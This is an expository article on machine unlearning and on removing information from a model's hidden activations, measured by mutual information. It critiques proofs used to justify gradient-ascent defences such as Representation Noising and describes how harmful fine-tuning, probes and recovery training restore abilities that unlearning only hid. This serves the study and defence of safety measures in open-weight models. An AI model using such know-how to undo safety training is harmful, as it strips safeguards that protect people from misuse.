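# Removing information from a neural network's hidden activations with mutual-information objectives

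## What it means for activations to carry information

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it no longer reflects some chosen part of what it learned, such as one person's records, hazardous knowledge, or the ability to write toxic text. Many unlearning methods work on the network's outputs. Others work on its hidden activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and aim to remove whatever supports the unwanted outputs. Their designers usually state that aim in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Representation Noising, a defence for openly released language models, is one such method.

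Privacy is one reason to remove information from a model. Laws such as the European GDPR give people a "right to be forgotten", but deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* that the problem has become more urgent as developers publish models such as Stable Diffusion and LLaMA, because anyone can then exploit private data that remain in the weights.

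The other main reason to remove information is to prevent misuse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further, and the developer can't intervene. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from the finding that harmful fine-tuning, which is further training on harmful examples, easily undoes the refusals a model learned in safety training. They add that closed models are also exposed, through fine-tuning services and stolen weights. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, name deepfakes and assistance with biological threats as the dangers. One proposed explanation for why safeguards are fragile is that they hide a harmful ability but leave the underlying information in place. If so, removing the information might give an attacker far more work.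 Much of the research on mutual-information objectives relies on that inference, which the 2026 paper disputes.

Papers on unlearning divide the data into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which holds the examples on which the model must keep performing. Safety papers use a "harmful" and a "harmless" dataset in the same way, but the harmful set is often a sample meant to represent an ability, and the model need not have trained on those exact examples.

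### From input to output probabilities

A neural network is a sequence of layers. The input X, say an image or a passage of text, first becomes a vector of numbers. Each layer then multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The vector this produces is the layer's representation of X, written Z. Each layer has its own representation, so a claim about Z is incomplete without the layer it refers to.

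The last part of the network is the head, and everything before it is the encoder. In the image classifiers that Jeon and colleagues study, the head is typically one to three linear layers. In a language model, the head computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. Given the text "The capital of France is", the model might assign a probability of 0.9 to "Paris" and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other tokens.

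"Output" here can mean either the true output, Y, or the model's prediction of it, Ŷ. The true output is the label in the dataset or the token that actually comes next in the text. Papers often use one letter for both, which has consequences described below.

Information theory deals with random variables, but a trained network usually gives the same activations every time it receives the same input. The randomness comes from the data. If an example is drawn at random from some distribution, such as questions about pathogens with their correct answers, then the input X and the answer Y are random, and so are the activations Z, because they are a function of X. Every quantity below therefore depends on both the network and the data distribution. The same layer might carry a lot of information about the answers to chemistry questions and none about the answers to football questions.

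### Entropy, mutual information and cross-entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rare outcomes carry more, and the entropy is the average over all outcomes:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

*A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) illustrates the formula with marbles drawn from an urn. If four colours are equally likely, each draw has an entropy of 2 bits. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the draw is easier to predict and its entropy is 1.75 bits. Papers on neural networks often use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats; one bit is about 0.693 nats.

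Conditional entropy, H(Y|Z), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average after an observer has seen Z. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

The mutual information between activations Z and a property Y is symmetric in the two variables. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Z and Y are independent. For discrete variables, it cannot exceed the smaller of their two entropies. Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, but mutual information captures statistical dependence of any form. This makes it attractive to a developer who wants to show that no information about Y remains in Z.

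Suppose that Y is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and that Z is a single bit that agrees with Y 90% of the time. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses the same arrangement to model a faulty disk drive that flips one stored bit in ten. Before seeing Z, an observer has no idea which way the coin fell, and H(Y) = 1 bit. After seeing Z, the observer gives probability 0.9 to one value and 0.1 to the other, so the remaining uncertainty is

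H(Y|Z) = 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

and I(Z;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Agreement of 90% turns out to be worth only a little more than half of the available information. At 70% agreement the figure is 0.119 bits, and at 50% it is zero, because Z is then an unrelated coin flip. At 10% agreement it is back to 0.531 bits, since an observer who knows that Z is usually wrong can simply reverse it.

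Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities that a model outputs. If a head assigns probability q(y|Z) to each possible answer y, its cross-entropy is the average of log(1/q(Y|Z)) over the data, which grows as the head gives less probability to the true answer. Language models are trained to minimise this loss. In the coin example, a head that assigns 0.9 to the value of Z and 0.1 to the other value has a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits, which equals H(Y|Z) and is the best possible score. An overconfident head that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 scores 0.677 bits, and a head that ignores Z and assigns even odds scores 1 bit. Z and I(Z;Y) are the same in all three cases.

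In general, I(Z;Y) equals H(Y) minus the lowest cross-entropy that any head could reach from Z. Rosati and colleagues use this relation in the 2026 paper. The loss of one particular head can overstate the remaining uncertainty about Y but not understate it.

### The data processing inequality

No amount of computation on X can produce a Z that reveals more about Y than X does. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a representation as a function of the input alone, possibly with some added noise. The network has no access to the true answer when it computes Z, so the three variables form a chain, Y – X – Z, in which Z is connected to Y only through X. For any such chain the data processing inequality holds. Weng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, state it in the form most useful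 here:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) and I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

Once X is known, Z adds no information about Y, so I(X;Y) equals the information that X and Z together carry about Y. That joint information is I(Z;Y) plus whatever X adds about Y once Z is known. The second term cannot be negative, which proves the first bound. Swapping Y and Z in the argument proves the other.

The data fix the upper bound I(X;Y), so changing the weights through unlearning cannot change how strongly a question determines its answer. It can only make the layers discard that connection. The bound I(X;Z) suggests a way to do this, because if Z carries almost no information about the input, it carries almost none about the answer either. But this bound limits information about the answer only when I(X;Z) is very small. Cutting I(X;Z) from 1,000 bits to 100 need not affect a yes-or-no answer, which takes up a single bit.

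The same reasoning applies from layer to layer. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, describe a network by how much information each layer retains about Y, and show that this amount can only fall or stay level from the input through the hidden layers to Ŷ. Later layers cannot restore what an earlier layer has lost, but a developer can remove information from the last hidden layer while the earlier ones still contain it. Skip connections complicate this picture because they carry a vector around a layer and add it back afterwards. Achille and Soatto point out that individual layers in such networks need not form a chain, although whole blocks still do. Modern language models have skip connections, so a measurement at one point inside a block may miss information that bypasses that point.

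All of this concerns the true output, Y. Tishby and Zaslavsky place Y and the prediction, Ŷ, at opposite ends of the chain Y – X – Z – Ŷ, because the prediction depends on X only through Z. It follows that I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z). However, I(X;Y) can exceed I(X;Z). For example, if a layer gives the same vector for every input, I(X;Z) = 0, but the questions still determine their answers, so I(X;Y) can be positive.

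The appendix to the 2024 paper by Rosati and colleagues uses Y for both the network's prediction and the true output. It draws the chain as Y ← Z ← X and describes Y as something the network predicts from Z, which fits Ŷ. But in a theorem it borrows for its main proof, Y is the ground truth. The distinction matters for removal because changing the head alone can bring I(Z;Ŷ) to zero. A head that outputs the same probabilities for every input makes its predictions independent of Z but leaves Z unchanged. An objective meant to remove an ability therefore has to refer to the true output.

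### The removal target

In Appendix A.1 of the 2024 paper, Rosati and colleagues define a representation Z as having no information about Y when I(Z;Y) = 0, and removing information as reducing I(Z;Y). The 2026 paper defines complete removal as I(Z;Y) = 0 and gives an equivalent condition, that no head of any kind that receives Z can achieve a lower cross-entropy than H(Y), the score for ignoring Z and always reporting how common each answer is. This condition is much stricter than requiring the model's existing head to fail. In the coin example, lowering the agreement from 90% to 70% removes more than three quarters of the information, but complete removal requires exactly 50%, because at 70% a suitable head can still do better than chance.

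The definition does not specify which data to use, and a careless choice makes the target trivial to meet. Suppose a developer wants an image classifier to forget the class "dog" and computes I(Z;Y) on the forget set alone. Every example there has the same label, so H(Y) = 0 and I(Z;Y) is already zero before unlearning. The calculation has to include images of other classes so that the label varies.

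Privacy research uses a different standard of success, the retrained reference, which is a model that the developer trains from scratch by the same procedure but without the forget set. Jeon and colleagues call unlearning "strong" when the unlearned model is indistinguishable from this reference. Approximate methods exist because retraining takes a lot of compute. A model can match the reference and still have I(Z;Y) above zero. For example, a classifier that has never seen a dog has learned about fur and legs from other animals, so its activations probably separate dogs from trucks to some extent. This is acceptable for a privacy claim, since the aim is to erase the influence of particular records, but it may not be for a developer worried about misuse, because people can also misuse an ability that the model pieced together from harmless data.

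### Testing what remains

I(Z;Y) cannot be computed exactly for most real networks because Z may have thousands of dimensions and the data are finite. Estimates for deep layers also depend heavily on the choice of estimator, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes. The model's output is a poor substitute for measuring I(Z;Y), since a feature the model no longer reports may still be present in its activations. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, after it had stopped reporting one feature. With the representation held fixed, restoring a single bias (a constant that the network adds before an activation threshold) partly recovered detection of the feature, because its signal had remained below the threshold.

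Researchers therefore train a probe, a separate predictor, to recover Y from frozen representations. If the probe beats the label-only baseline on fresh examples, the information is present. Otherwise, the information may be gone or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

The other common test is recovery fine-tuning, in which researchers train the unlearned model further and measure how quickly the removed behaviour returns, for instance by counting the updates before the loss on the harmful set falls below a threshold. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that residual knowledge can re-emerge under such training even when the new data are unrelated to the erased knowledge. Unlike a probe, which reads the activations of the model as released, fine-tuning changes the weights that produce those activations, so its outcome also depends on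 how readily the network learns.

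## Why a higher task loss does not show that information is gone

The most direct way to try to remove an unwanted ability is gradient ascent, which trains a network to raise its task loss on the forget set. The task loss is the cross-entropy of the network's predictions, so after enough gradient ascent the network gives the true answers very little probability. Some unlearning papers, including the one that introduced Representation Noising, take the higher loss to mean that I(Z;Y) has fallen. But a change to either the representation or the head can raise the loss.

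### Splitting the loss into two parts

Suppose a head q receives the representation Z and assigns a probability to each possible answer. For a particular value z, let p(y|z) be how often the answer y is correct among the inputs that produce z. The head's average loss at z is

Σ p(y|z) log(1/q(y|z)) = Σ p(y|z) log(1/p(y|z)) + Σ p(y|z) log(p(y|z)/q(y|z))

The first sum on the right is the uncertainty about Y that remains at z. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the head's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is never negative: because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, which is at most log 1 = 0. It is zero only when the head reports the true frequencies exactly. Averaging over all values of z gives

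loss(q) = H(Y|Z) + gap(q)

where gap(q) is the average KL divergence. In the earlier coin example, the overconfident head's loss of 0.677 bits consists of 0.469 bits of H(Y|Z) and a gap of 0.208 bits.

The lowest loss any head can reach is therefore H(Y|Z), which proves the relation stated earlier, the best-predictor identity:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − min loss(q), with the minimum taken over all possible heads

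For a single head, the gap has to be added back:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − loss(q) + gap(q) ≥ H(Y) − loss(q)

Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, derived this lower bound for the opposite purpose, to send as much information as possible through a noisy channel. They maximised the bound because they could not compute the mutual information itself in most cases. Their algorithm alternates between improving the encoder with the decoder fixed and refitting the decoder to the new encoder. Raising a lower bound eventually forces the information up too, but removing information requires an upper bound, because lowering a lower bound does not limit how much information remains. Upper bounds are harder to get because, according to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), they require a known conditional distribution, which most lower bounds do not need.

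A rise in the loss can come from a rise in H(Y|Z), a rise in the gap between the loss and H(Y|Z), or both. If the data stay the same, H(Y) is constant, so only the rise in H(Y|Z) reduces the information Z carries about Y. H(Y|Z) cannot exceed H(Y), but the gap can grow without limit, and both count equally toward the loss that gradient ascent maximizes.

### A head that is reliably wrong

The loss can be high even when no information is gone. As an extreme case, let Y be a fair bit and let Z equal Y, so Z carries the full 1 bit of information about Y. The table compares three heads that read this Z.

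| Probability the head gives to the true value | Loss (bits) | Lower bound on I(Z;Y) (bits) | Actual I(Z;Y) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0145 | 0.986 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 6.64 | −5.64 | 1 |

The head in the last row assigns 99% probability to the wrong value every time. Its loss is log₂(100) = 6.64 bits, far worse than guessing, and the bound it gives is negative and therefore useless. Barber and Agakov also got negative bounds in their experiments when the decoder was poor. Swapping this head's two outputs turns it into the head in the first row and lowers the loss to 0.0145 bits. The swap requires no new information about Y, because Z already contained everything needed to answer correctly.

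This head could not be wrong so often unless Z still contained information about the answer. If Z were independent of a fair bit, any head predicting that bit from Z would be right half the time. With ten equally common answers, a head can be wrong every time only if Z contains at least log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.152 bits about the answer. So accuracy well below chance on a balanced task is evidence that information remains. This does not apply to a forget set with only one label, such as "dog", because a head can fail on every example there by never answering "dog".

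A high loss doesn't prove that information is present, either. If Z is pure noise and the head always assigns 99% probability to the value 1, it is wrong on half the examples, and its average loss is 3.33 bits. To learn how much information remains, one has to look for a head with a lower loss.

### The theorem behind gradient ascent

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) published a proof in *Non-Transferable Learning* that a rising loss means falling information. They wanted to protect commercial image classifiers by making them work on authorised kinds of data and fail on others. Their basic training loss is the error on authorised data minus the error on unauthorised data, which they scale by 0.1 and cap at 1. Their Theorem 1 is meant to show that this also removes information about the labels. It states that if the classes are balanced, I(Z;Y) decreases whenever the KL loss between the predicted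 and true labels increases.

The proof assumes a chain Z → Ŷ → Y, in which the representation Z is connected to the true label Y only through the predicted label Ŷ. The data processing inequality then gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Ŷ;Y). Wang and colleagues also assume that the true and predicted labels are both spread evenly over the K classes and that training barely changes this. They argue that as the loss rises, the predicted label matches the true label less often, so I(Ŷ;Y) falls and I(Z;Y) must fall with it.

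The main problem is that the proof assumes the wrong Markov chain. The correct chain is Y – X – Z – Ŷ, which gives I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y), the reverse of the inequality the proof uses. Both inequalities can hold only if the two quantities are equal, which means that the predicted label keeps all the information Z has about the true label. A classifier's top prediction seldom does, because it omits details such as how confident the network was and which class came second.

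Even when the chain does hold, the theorem can fail. In the swapped-head example, the predicted label is always the opposite of the true one, so it preserves all the information, and both labels are evenly spread. Every stated assumption holds, but the loss goes from 0.0145 to 6.64 bits while I(Z;Y) stays at 1 bit. The faulty step is the one from fewer matches to less information. Suppose the prediction is correct with probability a and the errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. Then

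I(Ŷ;Y) = log K + a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(K − 1))

With ten classes, the information is 3.32 bits at 100% accuracy and falls to zero at 10%, which is chance. As accuracy drops below chance, the information rises again, to 0.152 bits at 0%. Wang and colleagues write that the derivative of the information with respect to the probability of a match is negative. That is true only below chance, and their conclusion follows only if the derivative is positive.

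The proof's step from a higher loss to fewer matches is also unjustified. If a binary head lowers its probability for the true value from 0.99 to 0.51, its loss rises from 0.0145 to 0.97 bits, but its top guess is still correct every time.

The theorem's conclusion is correct under some conditions, but ordinary gradient ascent guarantees none of them. In the simplest case, the head is always the best possible one for the current representation, so the gap is zero and each bit added to the loss is exactly one bit removed from Z. A developer could approximate this by refitting the head after every change to the encoder and counting only the increase in loss that remains. The conclusion also holds under Wang and colleagues' assumptions if accuracy stays above chance, the errors stay evenly spread, and a higher loss comes with fewer correct guesses.

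Wang and colleagues warn that their basic loss might change the classifier but have little effect on the encoder, which they call the feature extractor. Someone with a few labelled examples could then easily restore performance by fine-tuning the classifier. They therefore added a term that pushes the representations of authorised and unauthorised data apart.

The 2024 paper on Representation Noising by Rosati and colleagues cites the theorem without that warning, as grounds for minimising I(Z;Y) "directly" through gradient ascent on harmful text. Its restatement omits the condition that the labels be balanced. When the labels are the next words in ordinary text, they are far from balanced, because a few words are much more common than the rest.

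A result in the same paper suggests that the theorem was not holding. Rosati and colleagues report that gradient ascent, combined with ordinary training on harmless text, did not effectively remove the ability to predict harmful text from the activations. They attribute this to I(Z;X), the information about the input, which they say could still be high even though I(Z;Y) was low. The best-predictor identity rules that explanation out, because if I(Z;Y) were low, no head could predict harmful text from Z much better than one that used only token frequencies. More likely, the loss rose while much of I(Z;Y) remained, which would also fit the weak resistance that gradient ascent gave Llama 2 in their fine-tuning tests. Representation Noising does not rely on the theorem alone, because it also has a term that acts directly on the activations. In the 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues note that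 one predictor's failure may only mean the information is hidden.

### A head that ignores one direction

The swapped head uses the information to produce wrong answers, but a head can also ignore the information. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a language model's last hidden layer can still encode a sensitive fact when the model's output reveals nothing about it.

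Reisizadeh and colleagues consider a single step of text generation. The context C consists of the prompt and the tokens so far. The network computes the representation Z = f(C), the head computes the token scores WZ + b, where W is a matrix and b a constant vector, and the model samples a token Ŷ from the resulting probabilities. (They write R for the representation and Z for the sampled token.) S is the sensitive content of the true response, such as the answer to a question about a particular author.

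The argument relies on the fact that adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Moving the representation Z one unit along a direction v changes the scores by Wv. Reisizadeh and colleagues call v "ε-insensitive" if all the entries of Wv lie within ε of some common number. When ε is zero, moving Z any distance along v leaves the output unchanged.

They then split the representation into parts:

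Z = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average representation, and μ_S is the average position along v of examples with sensitive content S. The term ζ is each example's deviation from that average, and ξ is everything perpendicular to v. This much is only geometry and holds for any representation. The theorem adds two assumptions, that ζ and ξ are jointly independent of both C and S, and that ζ follows a normal distribution with variance τ². It concludes that

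I(S;Z) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²) and I(S;Ŷ|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

where N(μ_S), the entropy power, measures how widely μ_S is spread. The first bound treats μ_S as a signal and ζ as noise on top of it, so the more the signal varies relative to the noise, the more Z reveals. For the other, changing S moves the scores by a common amount, which softmax cancels, plus a remainder in proportion to ε. The encoder determines the first bound and ε depends only on the head. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that the output can leak nothing while the representation holds as much information as one likes.

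The assumptions do not hold for this network. Z is a function of C, so C and S together determine ζ and ξ. A quantity determined by C and S can be independent of them only if it is constant. The noise would then have zero variance, which contradicts the assumption that it is normally distributed with variance τ².

The output bound has a different flaw, because it limits a quantity that is already zero. The context fixes the scores, so the only remaining randomness is in the draw of a token, which is independent of S. So I(S;Ŷ|C) = 0 for every head, including the original model's head, which answers each sensitive question correctly. The leak that matters is I(S;Ŷ), without conditioning on the context, because it measures whether the outputs vary with the sensitive content across questions.

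The bound on the representation is also uninformative. S comes from a response made of discrete tokens, so μ_S takes only discrete values and has no continuous density. Its entropy power is therefore zero, and the bound reduces to I(S;Z) ≥ 0, which is always true.

The main idea survives all of this, as a small deterministic network shows. Let the context contain two independent facts, a harmless one, A, and a sensitive one, S, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The encoder copies them, so Z = (A, S). The vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" and "no", and the original head gives them these scores:

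yes: 5S, no: −5S

The model says "yes" with a probability of more than 0.9999 when S is +1 and less than 0.0001 when S is −1, so its output reveals the sensitive fact almost perfectly. Now suppose that unlearning changes only the head:

yes: 5A + 3S, no: −5A + 3S

The sensitive fact S adds the same amount to both scores, so softmax cancels it and the output depends only on A. I(S;Ŷ) has fallen from almost 1 bit to exactly zero. But the encoder has not changed, so I(S;Z) is still 1 bit, and putting back the old head restores the old answers.

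The output half of the theorem can be repaired similarly. It is enough to assume that ζ and ξ are independent of S, though they may depend on the rest of the context. The original proof, without the conditioning on C, then gives I(S;Ŷ) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S). If the weights on S in the example were 3.1 and 2.9 instead of both being 3, ε would be 0.1 and the output could carry at most 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) of information about S.

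Even the repaired version applies only when the sensitive content affects Z along a single direction. A real language model probably encodes a fact along many directions, mixed with related facts, and a head that does not use one of them may still use the others. The theorem therefore shows that information can remain in Z unused by the head, but not that any particular unlearning method leaves it there. Reisizadeh and colleagues support the claim about actual methods by training probes on the activations of each layer.

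### Changing only the last layer

Jeon and colleagues built head distillation, a method that deliberately hides information, to find out whether the standard tests would detect this. The method starts from a copy of the original classifier and freezes its encoder, so that training can change only the head. The original model serves as the teacher, but its score for the class to be forgotten is set to minus infinity. This gives that class a probability of zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they sum to one. The new head learns to reproduce these edited outputs on the training data.

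Head distillation was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, using a ResNet-18 network whose head is a single linear layer. The task was to forget one class. Head distillation took 6.2 seconds, 30 to 60 times faster than the five unlearning methods it was compared with. Retraining from scratch took about two and a half hours.

Head distillation succeeded on the usual output tests. The model classified no image of the forgotten class correctly, and its accuracy on the other classes held up. Jeon and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data. Head distillation did better on this test than all five competitors, and it came second on a measure of how closely the outputs match those of the retrained reference. But the encoder was identical to the original, so every layer before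 the head carried exactly as much information about the forgotten class as before.

Head distillation deliberately leaves the hidden representations alone, but methods that are free to change the whole network can also leave them mostly intact. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) compares models unlearned in the normal way with versions in which the same algorithms could change only the final layer. The two kinds of model had very similar representations. Since the final-layer versions keep the original representations, this suggests that full unlearning had largely kept them too. The paper proposes that this happens because changing the last layer is enough to do well on tests based on outputs.

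Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, explain geometrically why it is so easy to suppress a class by changing the last layer. Late in training, a classifier's features for each class tend to bunch tightly around their average, and the last layer's weight vector for that class points towards that average. Turning the vector away is enough to suppress the class. After unlearning, Gao and colleagues found that the weight vectors for the forgotten classes were misaligned with their features, while those for the retained classes stayed mostly aligned. When they restricted existing unlearning methods to the last layer, accuracy on both the forgotten and the retained classes was comparable to that of the full methods.

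They also trained a new linear head on the frozen features, which amounts to looking for a better q. With one CIFAR-10 class forgotten, a method that gives the forget set random labels cut accuracy on that class from 94% to zero, but the new head brought it back to 92%. For a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set, the new head reached 67%, compared with 77% for the reference model retrained without the class. By this measure, that version of gradient ascent left less information about the class in the features than retraining did, though a good deal remained.

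## What kind of information training can reduce in a deterministic network

Gradient ascent can raise the loss by changing only the head. In a language model, even a method that changes the activations usually leaves I(Z;Y) unchanged. Most language models are decoder-only transformers, in which the activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that such a network almost surely gives every prompt a different hidden state. The hidden state therefore determines the prompt, so it contains all the information the prompt has about the answer.

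### Different prompts, different states

The theorem concerns the final-layer activations at the last token, from which the model predicts the next token. It assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near any point. Softmax and smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU qualify, and all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use such functions. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Training must consist of finitely many steps of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

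The proof starts with two prompts, s and s′, and the squared distance between their states when the weights are θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off all the layers and giving those tokens different input vectors separates them. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first position where they differ to the last position. The probability that the two prompts collide under random initial weights is therefore zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

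Training might still move the weights to values that cause a collision. A gradient step of size η moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), and the derivative of this map is I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Where the determinant of I − ηH is non-zero, the step cannot flatten a region of weight space that has volume into one with zero volume. The determinant is also real-analytic, so a single point where it is non-zero is again enough to show that it is non-zero almost everywhere. At all-zero weights it equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where d is the width of the representation and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over tokens and the target distribution. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive.

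Experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. Their collision threshold was a distance of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the final layer. They also put 10,000 different passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The next word was always "dog", but the final-layer states in Mistral-7B were at least 3.49 apart.

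Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the states at every position of one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. They leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last state alone.

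### Training on a removal loss

The theorem covers ordinary gradient descent on the cross-entropy, which unlearning does not use, so it does not directly apply to unlearning. It does extend to gradient ascent, because at all-zero weights the non-zero eigenvalues of H come in pairs, +‖w‖ and −‖w‖. Reversing the step therefore leaves the determinant unchanged, and the rest of the proof still holds.

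Other removal losses act on the activations, for example by pushing them towards random noise. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) gives a more general result that covers these losses. It applies at every layer and to any smooth loss, provided that the determinant is non-zero for almost all weights. It does not cover gradient clipping, hard limits on the weights or low-precision updates, which are common in practice. Without the guarantee, collisions are possible but not certain. The collision tests used ordinary models, so they do not show whether collisions occur in unlearned ones.

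Some weights do produce collisions, and a removal loss can be lowest at those weights. In the 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues consider a linear layer, Z = Wφ(X) + b, with a loss that pulls Z towards a constant vector u. The loss is lowest at W = 0 and b = u, where the layer outputs u for every input and I(Z;Y) = 0.

Gradient descent normally approaches such a point without reaching it. Suppose φ(X) is a fair coin flip recorded as +1 or −1, Z = wφ(X), and the loss is ½w². Each step of size η multiplies w by 1 − η. If w starts at 1 and η is 0.1, w is about 0.000027 after 100 steps. Z still takes two different values, so it carries the full 1 bit. Only η = 1 would bring w to zero, and the determinant condition excludes that value.

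The theorem does not cover the many image classifiers that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU layer can map two inputs to the same vector over a whole region of weight values, so training can reduce exact information in that layer.

### Why the mutual information stays fixed

If Z determines X, no uncertainty about X remains once Z is known, so H(X|Z) = 0 and

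I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(X)

The data processing inequality for the chain Y – X – Z gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). But X is now also a function of Z, so Y – Z – X is a chain as well, and I(X;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y). Together they give

I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)

The right-hand sides depend only on the data. A transformer therefore has the same I(Z;Y) for chemistry questions and their answers when its weights are random, after it has learned chemistry, and after unlearning. In the formula loss = H(Y|Z) + gap, H(Y|Z) stays fixed at H(Y|X), so gradient ascent raises the loss only by increasing the gap.

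The hidden activations Z can carry information about the answer to a chemistry question even if the network has random weights and has learned no chemistry. Mutual information counts what any predictor could extract from Z, including one that reconstructs the question and then answers it using chemistry knowledge built into the predictor. A transformer can therefore achieve complete removal only at exceptional weights, or if the question carries no information about the answer.

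### Rounding, noise and the difficulty of inversion

Computers store activations with finite precision, and rounding can merge states that differ only slightly. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no collisions at 8 bits per number but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Among 100,000 equally likely prompts, that many collisions would reduce I(X;Z) by at most 0.034 bits out of 16.6. Rounding the weights doesn't reduce the precision of the activations, and Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights.

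Adding random noise to Z has a larger effect. In the coin example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ limits the information to

½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²)

With σ = 0.01, the noisy representation carries almost 1 bit before training and at most 0.000005 bits after 100 steps. This reduction depends on the chosen noise, since almost the full bit remains after training when σ = 0.000001. Rosati and colleagues (2026) note that rounding or noise defines a different information channel. The released network adds no noise, so anyone who runs it can read Z directly.

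Even without noise, extracting the information takes computation, and the amount depends on the method. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) describes attempts to recover ten-token prompts from the final layer of GPT-2 Small. Unlike SIPIT, its method searches over continuous vectors and chooses a token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly in one setting. With twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5%, at 27.5 seconds per token. Most failures involved common function words, whose input vectors have many close neighbours. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the methods, at 0.65 seconds per token. The hidden states determined the prompts in all these tests, so the differences came from the search.

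### Usable information

Researchers usually deal with this problem by limiting the predictors. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, choose a family V of allowed predictors and define the usable information, or V-information, as

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

Here H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest cross-entropy that predictors in V can reach from Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach without seeing Z. The family must let a predictor ignore its input, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If Z and Y are independent, I_V is zero for every family, but it can also be zero for a particular family when Z and Y are dependent.

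Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. The encrypted text has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text does, but an ordinary language-processing program can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not contradict the data processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any. Similarly, training a transformer leaves the exact information in each layer unchanged but makes some of it much easier for later layers to use, and unlearning can make it harder to use again.

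The exclusive-or function shows how much the choice of family matters. Let A and B be independent fair bits, let Z = (A, B), and let Y be 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Z determines Y, so I(Z;Y) = 1 bit. A linear predictor computes a score c + w₁A + w₂B and turns it into a probability that Y = 1. This probability is above one half when the score is positive.

| A | B | Y | Linear score |
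|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | c + w₂ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | c + w₁ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | c + w₁ + w₂ |

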